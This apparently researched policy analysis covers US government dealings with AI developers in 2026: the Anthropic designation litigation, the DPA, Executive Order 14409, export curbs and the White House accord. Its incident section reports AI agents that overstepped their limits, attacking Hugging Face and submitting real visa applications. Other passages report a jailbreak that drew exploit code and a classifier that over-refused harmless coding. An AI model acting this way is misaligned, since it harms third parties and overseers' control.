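Even so, Michael kept negotiating with Anthropic. On 2 March he signed a four-page memorandum describing the company as a hostile party that might disable or alter Claude during a war. Two days later he emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Lin found the two documents hard to reconcile. They make more sense if the designation was partly meant to pressure Anthropic.

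### Two designations and two court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate procurement laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
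| Practical result | The designation is void, and the court also blocked the government-wide ban | The designation stands, so contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon |

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In August she found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she made her injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay.

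The government's technical argument had largely failed by then. Michael had warned of backdoors in his memorandum, but Anthropic showed that it could not access or alter a model after delivering it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining claim was that the government could no longer trust the company.

The D.C. Circuit had been more deferential from the start. On 8 April, with the United States at war with Iran, the court declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

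In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that Section 4713 does not require a bad motive. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

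The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Lin's evidence concerned models that Anthropic had already delivered, while Katsas worried about how the company might build the next one. But the department tests each new Claude model before using it, and Lin pointed out that officials never explained why those tests would miss a hidden change.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, it argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed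 pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November the court had not announced a decision, so the September ruling is the latest.

Michael told CNBC the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company would not allow battlefield management or weapons development, both much broader categories than the two uses in the court record.

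### What the DPA could have compelled

Hegseth never issued a DPA order, so no court has ruled on whether he could have. The best guide to that question is *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026), written between the meeting and the deadline. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but his analysis favours the government on one important point.

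Biden had used the Defense Production Act on AI developers only to collect information. Hegseth was apparently threatening to use Title I, which officials routinely use to get priority for their orders, including orders for software. A priority order for Claude would have given the Pentagon faster access to the same service other customers get, which Anthropic wasn't refusing to provide.

Hegseth would have needed Title I's broader powers to override the usage policy. They let the president make companies accept contracts, and let him allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defence. Officials used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but have barely used it since. Rozenshtein therefore asks what exactly the government would demand.

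#### The same model on different terms

If officials had demanded the existing Claude model without the two contractual limits, they could have argued that the product was the same because its weights would not change. Only the terms of sale would have been different, and the allocation power explicitly covers conditions.

Anthropic could have replied that its usage policy was part of the service and that it didn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. It could also have cited Commerce Department regulations, which let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is certain to win, and that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

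#### A retrained model

A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in refusals would be harder to defend, because the result would look much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the DPA lets them order things a company does not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, disagrees. He argues that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. The regulations partly support him, because by default a company may reject an order for something it does not supply.

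The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under ambiguous laws, as in its ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would still have had one argument from the text, because the act defines services to include developing critical technology.

Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge refused one of those requests because Congress had not given the government that power. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, since Congress wrote that law to let it direct industry, but judges might still hesitate to make a company build something contrary to its product. Anthropic could also have argued that training decisions are expression, which would raise an unsettled First Amendment question.

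The court records leave some doubt about whether the Pentagon would have needed to demand that Anthropic retrain Claude or only that it change the contract. Lin describes the two limits as purely contractual, which suggests that the contract change, the easier demand, would have been enough. But Katsas relied on Anthropic's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. If Claude itself refused a task, deleting a contract clause would not have helped, and officials would have had to ask for retraining.

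#### The value of an untested threat

A company that defies a DPA order risks criminal penalties, so Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a judge to suspend the order within days. Hegseth would not have needed to win that case if the threat alone had persuaded the company, but it did not.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that Hegseth's threat against Anthropic could destroy the bipartisan consensus behind the Defense Production Act.

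Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, said the threat was likely the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in American history. That seems right if the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to redesign Claude's safeguards, but it is an exaggeration if officials only wanted to delete two contractual limits.

### Did the state take control of a leading developer?

By early December 2026 it had not. In *AI 2027*, officials plan to use the DPA in August 2027, after Chinese spies have stolen a model and when AI makes research 25 times faster. Hegseth threatened to use it in February 2026, eighteen months earlier, over a model that its own developer considered too unreliable for autonomous weapons. The threat came earlier, and with less capable AI, than the scenario assumed.

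But the *AI 2027* plan would strengthen the leading developer, whereas Hegseth wanted to use one company's product on his own terms. When he failed, he dismissed the company. The government would hardly have done that if it had believed Anthropic was about to build superintelligence.

The designation hurt Anthropic's business but gave officials no say over its research. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with concerns, and it estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. On 7 April, less than six weeks after the ban, it announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials beforehand, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model that month. In June the administration briefly restricted two other Anthropic models through export controls. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre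 Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November, a record for any company.

The designation also did not meet the May 2025 forecasting workshop's definition of a government-led project, because it gave officials neither control over development nor the finished model. Even a successful DPA order for unrestricted Claude would have let the Pentagon use a model but not control what Anthropic trained next.

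The effect on other companies may be larger. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute argued that blacklisting Anthropic would show many other firms what the government was willing to do to them. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that defence contracts would be the government's main way of influencing developers, but not that a developer would refuse the terms.

#### Soft nationalisation or a procurement dispute

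The dispute revived interest in Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government-led AGI project. In their April 2026 Atlantic article, *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI*, Wong and Shroff described "soft nationalization" through military contracts, board appointments and federal officials placed inside AI companies. Aschenbrenner had forecast that Washington would be debating an AGI Manhattan Project by 2026 or 2027. They wrote that he "may have been prescient", and cited Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act.

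Aschenbrenner was right that people would be discussing nationalisation. Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Palantir's Alex Karp all talked about it publicly in the weeks before TBPN Digest published *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026). According to that article, the economist Tyler Cowen opposed the idea because he thought it would make America lose its lead. This talk fulfils Aschenbrenner's prediction about the mood in Washington, but not his forecast of the Project itself, which runs to the end of 2028.

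The administration's lawyers have come closest to calling this an ordinary procurement dispute. They told Lin that it concerned contract terms and involved no speech, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that they say the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. Their description fits the negotiations up to 24 February. An ordinary buyer would then have ended the contract and hired another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help the department switch. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, points out that officials instead bypassed normal procurement and used a rarely invoked security law.

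"Soft nationalisation" is also a poor name for the designation, because the government gave up access to the company's products. The term better fits the threatened DPA order, which would have let the government use a private company's work as it wished without buying the company.

#### The stake in Intel

In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, which is a clearer case of state ownership, though a mild one. Under the terms Intel announced, the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority control of its chip factories. The government therefore got less say over Intel's decisions than Hegseth demanded over Anthropic's contract, even though it owned no shares in Anthropic.

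The Intel deal would be hard to repeat with a leading AI developer. The government paid Intel with grants it already owed the company, and it owes Anthropic nothing comparable. Published estimates of Anthropic's value after its listing all exceed $1 trillion, so a 10% stake would cost more than $100 billion. The government would still have to pay if it seized the shares, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

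## Government testing before release, April to August 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it held back from the public. Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no patch exists.

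Human experts find such flaws too, but far more slowly, so whoever gets a model like Mythos first has a head start in repairing software or breaking into it. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

The July 2025 AI Action Plan had warned that the most powerful models might soon help with cyberattacks. Mythos made this an immediate problem for the administration. Anthropic, a private company that the Pentagon had just labelled a supply-chain risk, was choosing which organisations could use the model to repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. When Anthropic proposed adding another 70 organisations, the White House objected, citing national security and questioning whether the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. The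 second reason suggests that officials also wanted the model for government use.

In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, met technology companies and trade groups to discuss the risks. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test the models that federal, state and local governments use. White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials wanted first access to new models but not the power to block their release.

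On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI's director Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, had also lost his job after four days because of the dispute with Anthropic. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to the company.

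### The order Trump decided not to sign

An early draft of the executive order would have made government review mandatory. A later draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before its release. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it." *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump had received calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology industry leaders.

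It is less clear whether the May version was still mandatory. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), citing Politico, describes a draft that "called on" developers to make their models available, which could mean a request or a requirement. The shorter review period is the best-documented change. The order Trump signed on 2 June requests access for up to 30 days.

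The difference matters to companies because the leading model changes every few months. A developer that waited 90 days could lose its lead to a competitor that had refused to take part, but evaluators would have had three times as long to find problems.

In a similar scene in *AI 2027*, tech industry advisers talk the president out of nationalising OpenBrain. In reality, people from the industry reportedly persuaded Trump to reconsider a much milder measure.

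### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The order's central measure is a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the benchmark and choose a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA.

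Biden's threshold was a published number of training operations, so a developer could work out whether a planned model would exceed it. Trump's benchmark measures the dangerous ability directly, which is better evidence of risk, but officials can apply it only once a model exists. Developers also can't see the threshold unless officials share it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that a developer would have limited means to challenge a designation based on classified evidence.

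The designation imposes no duties on the developer. Agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

- ask whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early.

The 30 days in the order come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though most press accounts describe them as coming before the model's release. A developer that follows the order therefore launches a model in three stages, first to the government, then to selected organisations and finally to the public.

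The government's part in choosing those organisations may matter more than the 30 days. Early access to a model like Mythos is valuable, and the law firm A&O Shearman notes that the order gives no criteria for selecting partners. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that officials could use this role against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that a reasonable worry. But a company choosing alone might favour its big customers, and the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that may need help.

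The Treasury had 30 days, until 2 July, to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The clearinghouse would coordinate searches for flaws, confirm the findings and decide which patches were most urgent. This is a sensible response to a model that finds thousands of flaws, since the people who write patches cannot fix them all at once. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. The defence and civilian agencies also had 30 days to take steps to protect their own networks.

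Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new AI models. The clause applies only to that section. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Commerce used that power against a frontier developer ten days later.

### The curbs on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially dangerous hacking help. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

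Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in any country. The rule covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, because it could not reliably check every user's nationality at once.

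| Date | Government action | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access to both models | Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement | Selected US organisations regain Mythos 5; Fable 5 stays off |
| 30 June | Commerce ends the licence requirement for both models | Fable 5 returns worldwide on 1 July; Mythos 5 remains limited to approved partners |

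#### The report from Amazon

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon supplies Anthropic and is a Glasswing partner.

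Anthropic repeated the tests on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 gave very little protection, at least against this technique.

These results come from a company defending its product. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said that Commerce assesses models at CAISI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not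 published an evaluation that would reconcile the two accounts.

#### The legal authority

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when foreign military intelligence services might obtain a product.

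The second ground was too narrow to cover what Commerce did. The regulation concerns military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to a foreign hospital, a Canadian programmer and Anthropic's staff. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no underlying technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and that bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already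 had the power.

The government's best reply is that a foreign company could extract some of Fable 5's abilities without stealing its weights, by training its own model on a large number of Fable 5's answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this argument as unlikely to succeed. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from finished software, with difficulty, yet export rules do not treat giving the finished software to a foreigner in the United States as a transfer of the source code.

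The process was equally disputed. In a letter of 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice procedure in the 2018 act. Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the measure and said the law did not require them to. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the curbs a week later, so there was little time to test them in court.

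#### Why Commerce lifted them

Commerce cited safeguards and Anthropic's cooperation as its reasons for relenting. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it found that appropriate safeguards were in place for the approved users and noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. When the remaining curbs ended, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

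Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. As a side effect, Fable 5 refused harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for government tests.

The classifier solved the specific problem that apparently led to the curbs. The promises went much further and covered future models, so the government probably also used the curbs to get a closer working relationship. Anthropic says it had already worked on testing with the government for nearly two years, and some of the promises build on that work.

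### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whom DW describes as vetted. OpenAI had previewed the model to the government and limited the launch at officials' request. It called this a "short-term step" while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process. No public order required OpenAI to agree, but its closest competitor's newest public model had been offline for two weeks.

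The White House said in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved of OpenAI's decision to release a model, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). That would make the order very different from a licensing system, in which a company needs permission to release a model. Trump had also not used the Defense Production Act.

Kessler was more direct about what could happen to a company that did not cooperate. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

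The framework is therefore voluntary in law, but the government can restrict companies that refuse it by other means. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". If the White House's account is accurate, that description is too strong for GPT-5.6. But it was literally true for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, because Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign users.

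The threat may be weaker than it looks, because a judge could decide that remote access is not an export. But a company that sued would risk having its best model offline during the case. Anthropic complied with the June letter the same evening even though it thought the government was wrong. It says it supports letting the government block unsafe releases if Congress creates a transparent and fair process for doing so.

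### What the administration had finished by August

A White House official announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials discussed the framework with a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. The officials did not plan to publish it, although the order required secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework.

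The known details come from people familiar with those discussions. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. One source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, several agencies would share the review, and developers should submit versions as close as possible to the one they plan to launch.

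Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. This is a strange gap for a policy about dangerous capabilities, because a check before release matters more for an open model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but no developer can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The exclusion may spare smaller developers paperwork, though some worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Chinese developers would be unlikely to join a voluntary American review even if it covered open models.

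Outsiders also don't know who the trusted partners are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials had not made clear whether foreign governments could qualify. According to Semafor, companies that had not been briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the terms. Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI oversight under civilian control, argued that this work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus."

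The White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders must rely on the White House's word about whether officials met the deadline. There is slightly more evidence about the clearinghouse. Anthropic promised on 30 June to participate, but that does not show that the clearinghouse was finding or fixing anything.

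The same secrecy makes it hard to say which models the government has reviewed. Fable 5 is the clearest case, because Anthropic says officials spent weeks before its launch trying to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 before releasing it. Both events happened before the framework was complete, so they don't show how the finished process works.

### What officials knew, and how early

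In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain privately briefs security officials in February 2027 on Agent-2, an unreleased model with alarming hacking abilities. Anthropic had privately briefed senior officials on Mythos, which also had alarming hacking abilities, by early April 2026, ten months earlier than in the scenario.

Agent-2 and Mythos 5 are close in hacking ability, which is what got officials' attention. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Measured by capability, Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore predicted the timing well, but this kind of AI and the government's knowledge of it arrived at an earlier date than in their story.

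They also predicted that officials would care about hacking. The benchmark, the clearinghouse and the June curbs all concern hacking, which is the ability that most interests officials in the scenario. Aschenbrenner also listed it among the abilities that might alarm Washington.

*AI 2027* underestimated how many people would know what new AI systems could do. In the story, about 50 officials understand what Agent-2 can do, and the public doesn't know. Anthropic announced Mythos publicly but held back the model. Anthropic also says it worked with the government for ten weeks, starting around the third week of April, and that this work involved the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, Commerce and the security agencies. Britain's institute helped test the safeguards on Fable 5 before its launch, whereas in the story it knows nothing about OpenBrain's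 new systems. Congress learned enough from public reports to question the June curbs within a week.

The Trump administration's response was also stronger than the new contract terms in the scenario. It objected to Anthropic's choice of users, asked OpenAI to limit a launch and forced a model out of use worldwide. The June letter also briefly kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's own models, much as some of OpenBrain's foreign staff lose access in the scenario's May 2027.

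But early access did not necessarily give officials good information. Three days after Fable 5 launched, Commerce intervened over an outside report, although government testers had already spent weeks on the safeguards. Either the testers had missed the technique in that report, which would be a failure of testing, or they had judged it unimportant and other officials disagreed, which would be a failure to use the test results. CAISI's reported praise for the safeguards makes the second explanation somewhat more likely.

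#### What a hacking test can miss

A benchmark of cyber skills provides little evidence about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. A model can be mediocre at hacking and still deceive the people testing it, or excel at hacking and follow its developer's instructions faithfully. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much a model speeds up AI research. According to one account of the leaked terms on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the terms don't seem to address many core concerns about AI safety.

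The benchmark is still likely to be useful as a warning. A model that can find and exploit flaws on its own must be good at long programming tasks, which are also a large part of AI research. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 improves at both hacking and AI research. If a developer submitted such a model because of its hacking skills, officials could also examine it for other dangers, provided the terms of access allowed that. CAISI's separate agreements already cover a wider range of tests, and its research on AI agents that cheat is directly relevant to misalignment.

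The timing of the tests is harder to fix. The order lets developers approach the government about models still under development, but the August framework reportedly calls for versions that are nearly ready to launch. Like the 2024 tests, those under the framework could therefore come too late for a model that its developer is already using in-house. The reported limits on employees' access during the review would help only in the last weeks before a launch.

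Biden's national security memorandum called for tests of whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models, but Executive Order 14409 does not. Officials who relied on the order could learn within weeks that a new model is exceptionally good at hacking and still not know that it already does most of its developer's research.

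## Agent incidents, the White House accord and a new Congress, July to December 2026

Executive Order 14409 dealt with models that developers were about to release, but the incidents in the summer of 2026 involved AI agents that developers were still testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. In late September, it disclosed that its models had also reached several federal websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said the models saw only public information on those sites and compromised nothing (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

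One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October.

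GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public heard about these incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers and the companies their agents had broken into. California already required large developers to report serious incidents, but state officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's threshold.

The developers responded before the White House did. OpenAI paused some training in August and again in September, and delayed its newest model. It called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that the industry should slow down so safety measures could catch up. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to the Associated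 Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). President Trump had rejected guardrails by 14 September. Axios reported his view that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The New York Post, which broke the story, said the inquiry had been under way for months. By 15 October the commission had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

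A company can't simply decline a subpoena, so the FTC could obtain documents the developers would not have volunteered. This makes the inquiry one of the most forceful parts of the federal response, though it received much less attention than the White House's announcements.

The FTC's main law is an awkward fit for the problem, however, because it protects consumers, while the known targets of the summer's agents were companies and government agencies. The commission would probably have to argue that a developer misled its customers about safety, or that its carelessness was likely to hurt them. The FTC had not said by 1 October whether it had found any violation. It had also been lenient towards AI companies, for example by setting aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

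### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, where six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

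The accord is one page long. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. The controls must also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
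4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

On paper, the accord's first promise improves on earlier policy because it covers training, when a model may already be able to break into someone else's computers. The companies' 2023 commitments and Executive Order 14409 both focus on testing before release.

The accord is not enforceable. The president's signature does not turn a joint statement into law, and the text contains no penalties and names nobody to rule on violations. It also sets no common test method and appoints no government auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own examiner. The reports go to the company's board, and the company does not have to show them to officials. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating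 ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

The FTC may be able to enforce the accord indirectly, by accusing a company of deceiving its customers if the company publicly promised these controls and did not have them. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to those customers. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord also includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

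On 3 December, administration officials met the six signatories to set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates make the promises easier to check, but the first deadline falls three months after the signing, and the companies can meet it largely by making appointments and announcements.

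#### A new name for AI

Trump also signed an executive order on 29 September, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November.

The order imposes nothing on developers, but it makes federal policy easy to misread when comparing it with the scenarios. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, while a federal document from October 2026 can use it to mean any AI. An agency may therefore set up a "super intelligence" office without having concluded that AI far beyond human ability exists or is close.

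### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its recommendations are due in 120 days, around 1 February 2027.

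The Force took up incident reporting almost at once. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it assigned Michael to design the reporting process. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The next day NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

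Michael is an odd choice for a process that depends on candour. In March he signed the memorandum that described Anthropic as a hostile party, and in November he still called the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's lawyers might well hesitate to send him an account of a recent accident.

On 17 October Clayton went further in a television interview with Lara Trump, the president's daughter-in-law. MeriTalk (2026) reports that he wanted Americans to know "the government is the cop on the beat" and cited the visa applications as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting. He also said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. He rejected the idea that a developer could escape responsibility because its agent had acted on its own, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

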